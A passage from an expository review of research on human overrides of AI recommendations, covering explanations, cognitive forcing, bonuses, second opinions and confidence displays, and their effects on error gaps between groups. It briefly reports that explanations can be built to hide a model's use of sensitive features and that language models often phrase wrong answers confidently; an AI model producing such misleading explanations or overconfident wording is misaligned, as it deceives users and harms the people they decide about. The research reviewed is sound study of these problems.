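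Training may have helped people use that information. Before the Colorado experiment began, workers practised on examples where the score should not determine the decision, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse in a family with no history. In Allegheny County, many workers had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than senior workers' did, with no sign that this pattern differed by the child's race. Corrective overrides could therefore become rarer as experienced staff leave. But judges also made bail decisions before they had scores, so experience alone probably doesn't explain why screeners differ from judges.

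#### Teams and defaults

Judges usually decide alone, but in Allegheny County a caseworker and a supervisor both reviewed each report and often consulted colleagues at nearby desks, and in Colorado the whole team had to agree. Discussion could expose one person's prejudice or oversight. In Colorado, the tool reduced some disparities in harm more when teams were larger, but the researchers did not assign team sizes at random, and no team in the experiment had only one member.

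The default action differed as well. Kentucky's recommendation was lenient, so a judge who overrode it was being stricter. Allegheny County's flag made investigation the default, so overriding it meant not investigating the family. Supervisors did this for 21% of flagged children, even though they had to document their reasons. The 41 wrongly flagged reports suggest that the default still had some influence. Colorado had no default, so its teams could treat the score as one more fact about a family.

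Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. A county could test the effect of the default by randomly hiding the mandatory flag on some high-scoring reports while still displaying the score.

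## Whether explanations help people override the right recommendations

Many researchers, companies and policymakers hope that people will catch a system's unfair errors if they can see why it made each recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2022 *Forbes* article claiming that financial firms already use such explanations to make sure their loan rates are fair.

An explanation can help people override the right recommendations only if it reveals the bias and they notice it. They then have to override the recommendations that the bias made wrong and keep the others. Random overrides can also narrow the gap in error rates between groups, so experiments on explanations need to measure both the gap and how well people tell wrong recommendations from correct ones.

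### How highlighted words explain a recommendation

Suppose a system reads a short online biography and predicts whether the person is a professor or a teacher. A simple model gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. If "research" counts 1.2 towards professor, "students" counts 0.8 towards teacher and the other words cancel out, the total is 0.4 in favour of professor. The model converts this into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or about 60%, and recommends "professor". The screen then shows "research" in blue and "students" in a paler orange, with the colour showing which occupation a word points to and the shade showing the size of its weight.

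More complex models have no such list of weights. A popular method called LIME estimates each word's influence by removing words and checking how the prediction changes. Without "research", the probability in this example would fall to about 31%, so the word would get a dark shade.

The highlights show which words moved the prediction, but not whether the prediction is right. A schoolteacher's biography might mention research from a university course taken years ago, and the word "research" would still be blue. The reader has to notice that the word is misleading here.

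### Two explanations for the same recommendations

In a 2024 experiment, Schoeffer and colleagues tested whether highlights help people tell which recommendations to override. They recruited 600 people online, asked each to judge whether 14 biographies belonged to professors or teachers, and paid a small bonus for each correct answer. Recruiters sometimes have to infer occupations from online text, and earlier research had found that algorithms doing this make more mistakes about people whose occupation is dominated by the other gender. In the researchers' data, 55% of the professors were men and 60% of the teachers were women.

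The researchers trained two models. One used 543 words related to the work, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used 214 words that predict gender, including "husband" and "wife" but also "dance" and "engineering". They then chose 14 biographies for which both models made the same recommendation. A third of the participants saw the work-related words highlighted, a third saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw no highlights. Everyone saw the same recommendations, so any difference in decisions between the three conditions had to come from the highlights or from chance.

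| Person | AI recommends | Biographies | AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, teacher | Teacher | 3 | Right |
| Woman, professor | Teacher | 3 | Wrong |
| Woman, professor | Professor | 1 | Right |
| Man, teacher | Teacher | 1 | Right |
| Man, teacher | Professor | 3 | Wrong |
| Man, professor | Professor | 3 | Right |

The AI was right about 8 of the 14 biographies (57%), and all six of its errors fitted a gender stereotype. It mistook three of the four women professors for teachers but none of the three men who were professors, a gap of 75 percentage points. The only teachers it mistook for professors were men, and that gap was also 75 points.

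| | AI alone | People, no highlights | People, work-related highlights | People, gendered highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.1% | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Gap in professors mistaken for teachers | 75 points | 19.3 points | Wider than with no highlights | 9.7 points |
| Gap in teachers mistaken for professors | 75 points | 19.0 points | Wider than with no highlights | Narrower than with no highlights |

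Neither kind of highlight made people more accurate. The differences between the three sets of participants were small and not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The highlights also didn't improve the ratio of corrective to detrimental overrides for either men's or women's biographies.

Gendered highlights changed how errors were distributed between women and men. People who saw them were more likely to reject "teacher" for a woman, whether or not she was one. They mistook fewer female professors but more male professors for teachers. The gap between women and men halved partly because decisions about men got worse, which is a mild form of levelling down.

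Work-related highlights had the opposite effect. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about men (p = 0.011), leaving more male teachers mislabeled as professors, and overrode more of its correct recommendations about women (p = 0.013). A recruiter shown these highlights would have seen a system using only sensible evidence, but would have made decisions with a wider gender gap than with no explanation.

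#### How much the participants did without explanations

Even the participants without highlights cut the AI's 75-point gap to 19, mostly because they overrode so many recommendations. They overrode half of the wrong ones and a third of the correct ones. According to the formula for the error gap, overriding at those rates removes about five sixths of any gap in the recommendations, which would reduce 75 points to about 13. These overrides improved accuracy by only about 2 points.

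The exact size of the reduction is a little uncertain. If the published error rates covered all 14 biographies, they would imply an accuracy of 58.1% without highlights, not 59.5%. The rates may leave out the two biographies on which the AI's recommendation went against the stereotype. If so, the reduction would be even larger, because the AI's own gaps on the other 12 were 100 points.

#### Why the extra overrides cost so little accuracy

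The mix of biographies also helps explain why people could shift their errors without becoming much less accurate. The AI recommended "teacher" for six women, three of whom were professors, and "professor" for six men, three of whom were teachers. Someone who rejected all 12 of these recommendations would have been right as often as someone who accepted them all.

In real use, a system would probably be right more often, because the researchers had removed easy biographies and both models did much better on the full test data. If only 20% of the "teacher" recommendations for women were wrong, ten extra overrides chosen at random would, on average, correct two errors and create eight. The gender gap might still shrink, but accuracy would fall substantially.

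Participants who became warier when they saw gendered highlights were arguably being sensible, if they judged the system by how well they expected it to perform. In the test data, the gendered model, which based its predictions on "husband" and "wife", scored 0.77 on a standard measure of classification performance, against 0.87 for the other model. The experiment removed this difference by selecting biographies on which the models agreed. But even if suspicion of the whole system was justified, it didn't help people identify which recommendations to reject.

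### Perceived fairness and overriding

After the task, participants who had seen highlights rated the AI's procedures on three statements about bias, ethics and the fairness of using the highlighted words. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.53 with work-related highlights and 2.54 with gendered ones, although both systems had made the same recommendations, with the same errors and 75-point gaps.

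Participants who thought the AI was unfair overrode it more often. Those who gave it the lowest fairness rating overrode an average of 52% of its recommendations (about seven biographies), compared with 31% (about four) for those who gave it the highest. Among participants who saw gendered highlights, corrective and detrimental overrides both increased at about the same rate as fairness ratings fell, so lower ratings were not associated with better overrides.

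Participants rated the AI's fairness after deciding whether to override it, so the ratings don't establish that a sense of unfairness caused the overrides. A participant who had disagreed with half of the recommendations may have judged the AI more harshly for that reason. The random assignment of highlights is better evidence. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary of the experiment, that participants overrode 4.5 percentage points more recommendations with gendered highlights than with work-related ones. This is consistent with perceived unfairness causing some overrides, though the effect is much smaller than the 21-point difference between the harshest and the most generous raters.

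Schoeffer and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this. Other researchers have shown that explanations can be built to hide a model's use of sensitive information, for example by crediting its predictions to innocent-looking features that correlate with gender. Such an explanation could make people think better of the system and override it less, while its errors stayed the same. Leaving gender out of the model doesn't solve the problem, because a model can produce a gender gap without using any openly gendered words, as the work-related model did here.

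The experiment is a limited guide to practice because the participants were not recruiters and each saw only one kind of highlight, whereas a real system would often highlight a mixture. Schoeffer and colleagues present their results as an example of how unreliable highlights can be and don't expect the same effects in every setting.

### When explanations make wrong advice more persuasive

In the occupation experiment, the kind of explanation determined whether people followed the AI more or less. In other settings, explanations have mostly made people follow it more, although the evidence is mixed. According to Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, many studies have found that explanations have no effect on appropriate reliance or increase over-reliance, while others have found that they improve reliance.

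In one large experiment, explanations only made the AI more persuasive. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Half of the photographs showed light skin and half dark skin. Each participant saw AI predictions that were right for ten photographs and wrong for two. Some participants saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence. Others also saw the parts of the image that influenced the AI's prediction, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an earlier language model that could analyse images.

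The table shows how the AI's help changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations gave the best overall result but did the most harm when the AI was wrong. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the written explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign for melanoma, so a layperson had little reason to object. *Fool Me Once?*, a 2024 experiment comparing written and visual explanations, similarly found that even a correct explanation can mislead people into agreeing with the AI when it is wrong.

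#### What this does to a gap between groups

Compared with a bare prediction, a written explanation added 4.8 points of accuracy when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases, the net effect of adding the explanation is

$$4.8\,p - 6.5\,(1-p) = 11.3\,p - 6.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

This is positive only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. In the experiment the AI was right 83% of the time, which gives 2.9 points and matches the difference between 7.7 and 4.8 in the table.

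Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time for patients with light skin and 70% of the time for patients with dark skin. If people react to the explanations in the same way for both groups, the explanations raise accuracy by 3.7 percentage points for light skin and 1.4 for dark skin. The gap widens by 2.3 points because the explanations help more when the AI is right more often. If the AI were right only half of the time for dark skin, explanations would lower accuracy for that group by almost a point while still raising it for light skin.

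Khanna, Wang and colleagues found similar effects among 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions and earned money for accuracy. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. Based on those figures, explanations improve overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. The threshold will vary with the task and the people, and people may also respond differently to a system that is wrong more often.

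Xu and colleagues' AI was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, so their experiment didn't test an AI that was less accurate on one skin tone. With its help, the gap in laypeople's accuracy between skin tones fell from 3.3 points to 1.7. This is weak evidence that AI assistance narrowed the gap, because the confidence intervals for the two estimates overlap a great deal. The comparison also combines all four kinds of help, so it doesn't show whether the explanations contributed.

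Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary-care physicians on a harder task, naming the condition. Written explanations helped the physicians whether or not the AI was right, but a prediction without an explanation helped them most. Medical knowledge may have protected them from wrong advice, but their leading diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could rarely turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

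### Bias that works through a proxy

The gendered highlights in the occupation experiment were easy to recognise. Real systems often don't take gender or race as inputs but pick up the same pattern from a proxy, such as postcode for race or length of credit history for age. An explanation can accurately show that a postcode lowered a score without the reader realising that the postcode is a proxy for race.

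*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations. Participants saw profiles of people applying for small loans, with details such as the loan's size and the applicant's occupation, and an AI prediction of whether each applicant would repay on time. Most of the data came from Prosper, an online lending platform. The researchers added either the applicant's gender or a university, which could be a women's college, and trained the AI to be biased against women or graduates of women's colleges.

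Each participant judged ten profiles, received some information about the system, and then judged ten more. In each set, the AI predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time. Some participants also saw a bar for every feature, showing how much that feature had pushed the prediction towards or away from repayment.

Explanations helped people notice that the AI was unfair when it used gender directly, but not when it used the university. In both cases, though, the explanations made people agree with the AI's biased predictions more often, and their decisions became less fair. Noticing the bias was evidently not enough to make people correct it.

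This seems to conflict with the occupation experiment, where openly gendered highlights led to more overrides and smaller gaps. The loan explanations showed gender alongside many legitimate factors, such as loan size, which may have made the prediction look reasonable overall. The gendered highlights would not have had this effect. The rental experiment is closer to the loan result, because its explanations made bids slightly more biased.

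#### Telling people about the link

Between the two sets of profiles, participants learned that the AI's rate of favourable predictions for women was less than 80% of its rate for men. Some of those who had seen universities also learned how strongly each university was associated with gender. The others learned only that models can use proxies in general.

When the system was directly biased by gender, telling people about the bias did little to change how fair they thought it was, since many had already noticed the problem. When the bias worked through applicants' universities, people became significantly more aware of the unfairness if they were told about both the bias and the link between university and gender, or about only one of these but also saw explanations. They then predicted repayment for more of the disadvantaged applicants, which made their decisions fairer.

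The study measured fairness by demographic parity, which ignores whether predictions are correct. In a set of ten profiles, a participant could achieve perfect parity by changing the prediction for one woman from "late" to "on time" and accepting the other nine. Parity would improve by the same amount whether she later repaid the loan or defaulted, so the result shows that people acted on the warning, but not that they overrode the right predictions.

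Everyone also received the warning before the second set, so practice could explain some of the change, and participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted to see after learning that the system treated women unfairly. Even so, the disclosures had an effect that the explanations alone had not. They described a pattern across many applicants, while the feature bars described only a single prediction.

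#### People who would rather not know

These experiments showed participants the explanation, but at work people can often choose whether to look at one. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) studied this choice with participants who acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They made decisions about real loans of $10,000, and an AI predicted the risk of default. According to the trial's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), participants decided whether to approve two loans or only one. Some participants' pay didn't depend on the outcome, while others earned more if borrowers repaid.

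When explanations revealed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or non-white, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, since someone who hasn't seen the penalty can follow the recommendation without feeling guilty. Participants avoided explanations less when these appeared to be purely financial or when demographic details were hidden, which supports that interpretation.

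Guilt may not be the only reason people ignore explanations. In a second experiment, Chan found that participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their own information and made decisions more accurate.

Lenders usually care whether borrowers repay, and their staff's pay may depend on it. An experiment that shows everyone an explanation and pays them a flat fee could therefore overestimate how often explanations lead to overrides in a real bank. The AI's recommendations maximised expected profit, so participants who overrode them were probably putting fairness ahead of profit rather than correcting a bad prediction.

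### Explaining the bias itself

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that a system could show people its bias directly if they struggle to infer unfairness from highlighted words or feature bars. *Help or Hinder?*, a 2023 study of people combining several rankings into one, had already found that people's choices moved towards the fairness measures on their screens. It also warns that people may trust these measures blindly. One participant set a fairness slider to its maximum and concluded that the ranking would then be unbiased.

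Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested the idea on parole decisions. They recruited 48 Americans, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Participants saw profiles based on the COMPAS data and decided whether to grant or deny parole. Each of them worked under three conditions, in varying order:

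- In the **unassisted condition**, they made 8 decisions without AI.
- In the **AI condition**, they made 16 decisions with a recommendation to grant or deny parole.
- In the **explained condition**, they made 32 decisions with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias.

A red line on the chart marked the size and direction of the AI's overall bias, and a bar for each feature showed how much that feature contributed. Participants could also point at a feature to see its effect on people of each race.

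The researchers made race and sex uninformative about reoffending by copying each criminal history and its recorded outcome into profiles of Black and white men and women. If participants consistently made more mistakes about one group, the cause would be the participants rather than the data.

The researchers simulated the recommendations and charts. They made the AI right exactly half the time for every group and generated the bias figures at random, spreading high-bias and low-bias charts evenly across the recommendations. Neither the recommendation nor the chart could therefore help anyone identify a wrong recommendation. If the charts made decisions fairer, they must have done so in another way, perhaps by making people more careful.

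Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. Participants agreed with 59% of the recommendations without the chart and 57% with it, not a significant difference. But the gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates shrank. Each participant's gap, ignoring its direction, averaged 26.6 points in the unassisted condition, 16.7 in the AI condition and 11.1 in the explained condition. Daish and colleagues concluded that fairness explanations made decisions fairer.

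#### How large a gap chance would produce

The number of decisions differed between the conditions, which strongly affects this measure. Suppose a participant has a 60% chance of being right about each candidate, whatever their race. In the unassisted condition, they judge four Black and four white candidates. They might easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. Because the measure ignores direction, another participant's gap in favour of the other group doesn't cancel it out. Even unbiased participants would therefore show a sizeable average gap.

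If a participant judges $n$ candidates of each race, the gap expected from chance is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.6\times 0.4}{n}} \approx \frac{55}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ percentage points}.$$

Four times as many decisions would halve the gap, even if the participants stayed the same. The approximation gives about 28, 20 and 14 points for the three conditions. The table uses exact probabilities, which are slightly lower.

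| | Unassisted | AI | AI with fairness explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Candidates of each race | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Average gap expected from chance | 26.7 points | 19.2 points | 13.7 points |
| Observed gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Observed gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |

The observed gaps are no larger than unbiased participants would have produced by chance, and most are smaller. They may be smaller partly because some participants leaned strongly towards granting or denying parole. Half of the candidates of each race had reoffended, so a participant who granted parole to everyone would be right about half of each group and have no gap.

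A small real improvement is possible. If the extra decisions alone had shrunk the unassisted gap of 26.6 points, the gap in the explained condition would have been about 13.6 points, and the observed gap was 2.5 points lower. But the standard error of that difference is about 2 points if the conditions are treated as independent, so the difference could easily be noise.

The results by sex support the same conclusion. The charts showed only racial bias, and participants received no warning about bias against men or women, yet the gap by sex shrank almost as much as the gap by race. Daish and colleagues regard this as a wider benefit of the explanations, but a larger number of decisions would have reduced both gaps even without such a benefit.

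#### The researchers' reply

Daish and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran a simulation with synthetic data before the experiment. They report that the variability introduced by the different numbers of decisions was not significant. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, which predicts a drop from about 27 points to 14. A simulation can fail to find a significant difference because it is too small or tests a different quantity. Repeating the simulation with 48 unbiased participants who are right 60% of the time, and reporting the average absolute gap in each condition, would resolve the discrepancy.

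The measure ignores the direction of each gap because, if some participants favour Black candidates and others favour white ones, their biases cancel out in an ordinary average, even though many candidates still receive unfair decisions. That concern is valid, but a measure that ignores direction needs a correction for chance, because otherwise it counts random gaps as bias.

The other error rates are based on even fewer decisions. In the unassisted condition, each participant judged only two people of each race who had not reoffended, so one mistake changed the participant's false positive rate for that race by 50 percentage points.

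Small numbers may also explain another of the study's results. The average share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% in the unassisted condition to 53% with AI and 63% with explanations, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Half of the candidates had reoffended and participants were right about 60% of the time, so they must have made more correct denials than wrong ones in total, which makes an average of 45% surprisingly low. The average could be this low if people who denied nobody parole, or nobody in some group, were counted as 0% correct, which would happen most often in the shortest condition.

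Participants found the system less usable with the chart, rating it 65 on a standard 100-point scale, compared with 73 without it. Even after watching an introductory video, they correctly identified the amount of bias shown on the chart only 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

A fairer test would give participants the same number of decisions in every condition. The researchers could also compare equal numbers of decisions in the existing data by repeatedly drawing 8 of the 32 explained decisions with the same balance of race, sex and outcome. If the gap in those samples were still well below 26.6 points, the explanations would account for some of the difference.

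## Ways to improve reliance and their effect on group gaps

Besides providing explanations, an organisation can try to improve reliance by changing how people work with the advice, how the system expresses it, or which cases people decide. The possible improvement depends on how well people and AI systems already perform together.

### People and AI compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone.

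The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The October 2026 run (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) covers 420 papers. In it, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The researchers checked only a small amount of the agents' work themselves, though an auditing model from a different company found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that complementarity is still uncommon.

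These averages don't show how often a combination wins, and results varied widely. In the 2024 analysis, much depended on who was better alone. When people were, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was, the combination trailed it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite one experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
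|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Compared with following the AI every time, people's overrides lowered accuracy by 4 points on the hotel reviews and raised it by 17 on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, complementarity will become harder to achieve as AI systems improve, because more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews.

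Neither analysis compared groups of decision subjects. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Such gains don't require people to get better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones, and the results are less encouraging in studies that measured reliance against correctness. Raees and Papangelis counted seven such studies in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made reliance less appropriate, and six with no explicit effect.

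### Making people decide first, or wait

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking much about the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people who were choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

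Less over-reliance is not the same as more discernment, which predicting first did not improve in the re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed.

The experiment used meals, which can't be sorted by demographic group, so it can't show how forcing affects error gaps between groups. The nearest evidence is the skin-disease experiment, where every doctor decided before seeing the AI's recommendation and the gap still widened among primary-care physicians. Deciding first may have kept the gap from widening further, but nobody tested the same doctors without that step.

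Cognitive forcing could also affect group gaps by helping some decision-makers more than others. If it mainly helps recruiters who like thinking hard, an applicant's chances depend more on which recruiter they get. These differences average out across groups if applicants reach recruiters at random, but not if different groups tend to face different decision-makers, as in Kentucky's courts.

### Paying people to work independently

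People may also accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the trouble. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe this with a simple model. Someone earns a reward $\gamma$ for a right answer, pays a penalty $\beta$ for a wrong one, and spends effort worth $\lambda$ if they work out the answer themselves. If the AI is right with probability $P_{AI}$ and the person with probability $P_H$, the person does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

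$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}.$$

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and avoiding the effort of working out the answer is worth 1 penny. A person who is right 80% of the time on their own should then accept the answer of any AI that is right at least about 63% of the time. If the AI is less accurate than they are, this is over-reliance, but telling them its accuracy wouldn't help because they already know it.

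The proposed remedy is a bonus for correct answers that people work out themselves. To cancel the effect of effort, the bonus must equal $\lambda/P_H$, which is 1.25 pence here. People earn it even if their answer matches the AI's.

Holstein and colleagues tested this on 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and either accepted the answer or moved to another screen to choose their own. A third of them got no bonus, a third could earn one on every image, and a third could earn one only when the AI was unsure. The maximum total pay was the same for everyone.

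| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI tends to beat people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Chose to answer alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

The bottom row makes the top one hard to interpret. Participants had already seen the AI's answer when they decided to work alone, and some admitted choosing that option just to collect the bonus. For accuracy, someone who chose to work alone and then gave the AI's answer still followed the AI. This probably explains how people who accepted fewer of the AI's answers could do better on the images where the AI was stronger.

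The targeted bonus seems to have improved discernment, because accuracy rose most where people tend to beat the AI. But the evidence is weaker than the published significance tests indicate. The overall gain in accuracy was one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations, and the standard error of a difference between conditions with 60 people each is normally about 0.18. The 7-point gain where people tend to beat the AI was 0.25 standard deviations, which could also be due to chance. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to participants with more precise results, but this could hardly make the estimates ten times as precise, as their significance tests would require. The fall in acceptance, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

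A targeted bonus could harm some groups because it pays people to check only the cases the AI is unsure about. If hiring software is confidently wrong about capable applicants from group B, reviewers earn no bonus for checking those applicants again. Pay can also work against fairness directly. The loan officers in Chan's study avoided explanations of bias when their bonuses depended on repayment.

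### Second opinions

Another way to catch a wrong recommendation is to ask another person or AI system. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, and then gave its final answer. Teams with AI did better than either people or AI alone. This fits the 2024 meta-analysis, since the question writers had looked for questions on which people and AI had different strengths.

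The second AI system didn't always help. Gor and colleagues found that under-reliance was 3.9% overall but rose to 64.5% when one of the AI systems agreed with the team's wrong answer. Because of that agreement, the teams mostly kept their answer even though a correct suggestion was also on the screen. The stronger teams were especially prone to this.

The value of a second opinion depends on how independent it is, as with expert panels. For example, the software wrongly recommends rejecting 10% of capable applicants in group A and 30% in group B. An employer could replace it with a majority vote of three reviewers, each with those same error rates.

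| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Three reviewers, independent errors | 2.8% | 21.6% | 18.8 points |
| Three reviewers who all make the same errors about group B | 2.8% | 30% | 27.2 points |

Voting works best when each reviewer is already accurate, so even with independent reviewers it barely narrows the gap between groups. If the reviewers share a prejudice about group B, group A gets nearly all the benefit and the gap widens.

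Mixing people with AI is more promising than adding more reviewers of the same kind. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than people or AI alone, because the two made systematically different errors. The effect on the gap between groups depends on whether their errors also differ for the patients who are most often misdiagnosed, which this finding does not establish.

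### An AI that argues the other side

Instead of a second adviser, the system itself could argue against the person. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, compared three roles for an AI. A total of 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, first alone and then with help:

- As a **recommender**, the AI gave its answer and highlighted the words for and against it.
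- As an **analyzer**, it highlighted evidence for and against every category and marked two as likely, without choosing between them.
- As a **devil's advocate**, it showed only evidence against the person's first answer and suggested an alternative, even when it agreed with the person.

Without AI, people were right about 80% of the time. The AI was right 90% of the time in half of the conditions and 65% of the time in the other half.

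The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance with both AI systems. This is expected, because an adviser that always objects gives no information about whether the person is wrong. With the accurate AI, people made the best final decisions when given a plain recommendation. With the weak one, the analyzer reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which suggests that people better judged when to rely on the AI. However, final decisions with the analyzer were significantly more accurate only in comparison with the devil's advocate.

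The results are preliminary. Each condition had just over 20 people, and the accurate AI was wrong on only two of the 20 items, so each person's over-reliance score was based on two answers. Participants also disliked the devil's advocate and didn't want to keep using it.

News items don't belong to groups either, but we can use the formula for the error gap to predict the effect of any remedy that only makes people override more recommendations. Suppose recruiters use the same software as before, and a devil's advocate makes them reject more of its recommendations, both right and wrong.

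| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 30% | 45% |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 10% | 25% |
| False negative rate, group A | 16% | 28% |
| False negative rate, group B | 28% | 34% |
| Gap | 12 points | 6 points |

The gap halves, although both groups are worse off. The same could happen with cognitive forcing or a bonus on every case.

### Advice that shows how sure the system is

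A more direct approach is to tell people which recommendations are likely to be wrong. A system's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the recommendations it marks as 80% certain are correct. A recruiter who sees calibrated confidence scores could follow the high-confidence recommendations and examine the others more closely.

The 2024 meta-analysis found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. One reason may be that people need the confidence score most when they disagree with the AI, and it can be unreliable in those cases even if it is reasonable overall. In the trivia tournaments, when people and AI disagreed, the AI's confidence was little better than chance at showing who was right. When one question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, the team correctly answered nitrogen.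 One AI gave the same answer with 87% confidence, but the other answered carbon with 93% confidence.

Confidence can also be calibrated overall but not for each group. Suppose hiring software marks every recommendation as 80% certain, but is right 90% of the time for group A and 70% for group B. If the groups are equally large, 80% is correct on average. A recruiter who would be right 75% of the time for either group, and can't otherwise tell the cases apart, should follow the software for group A and their own judgment for group B. But because the recruiter sees 80% in every case, they always follow the software, and group B ends up with 30 errors per 100 applicants instead of 25. Checking calibration separately for each group would reveal the problem, provided the outcome labels are sound.

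#### Uncertainty in words

Language models usually express confidence in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people to answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When its answers included first-person doubts such as the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and were more accurate. They seemed to be more accurate because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

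Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested other features of such answers on 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources are probably useful because they give people something to check, whereas an explanation only adds more statements from the model. In the trivia tournaments, explanations that cited specific clues from the question also helped teams give up wrong answers.

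These experiments measured effects on users as a whole. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, compared users of five languages. In all five, models often used confident wording in answers that were wrong. They hedged most in Japanese and sounded most certain in German and Mandarin. People reading Japanese were also more likely than people reading English to rely on hedged answers. The same hedge may therefore make English speakers cautious but have little effect on Japanese speakers.

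The groups affected here are the people who use the advice, not the people they make decisions about. When people ask a chatbot about their own health, they are in both groups. If the chatbot's wording misleads speakers of one language more than speakers of another, the speakers it misleads more will act on more of its mistakes.

### Sending chosen cases to people

All of these remedies show a person every recommendation and rely on that person to judge which ones to follow. The alternative, which researchers call learning to defer, is for the system to handle some cases and pass the rest to a person. The 2026 meta-analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this comparison was exploratory. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether dividing the work helps.

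#### How the rule works

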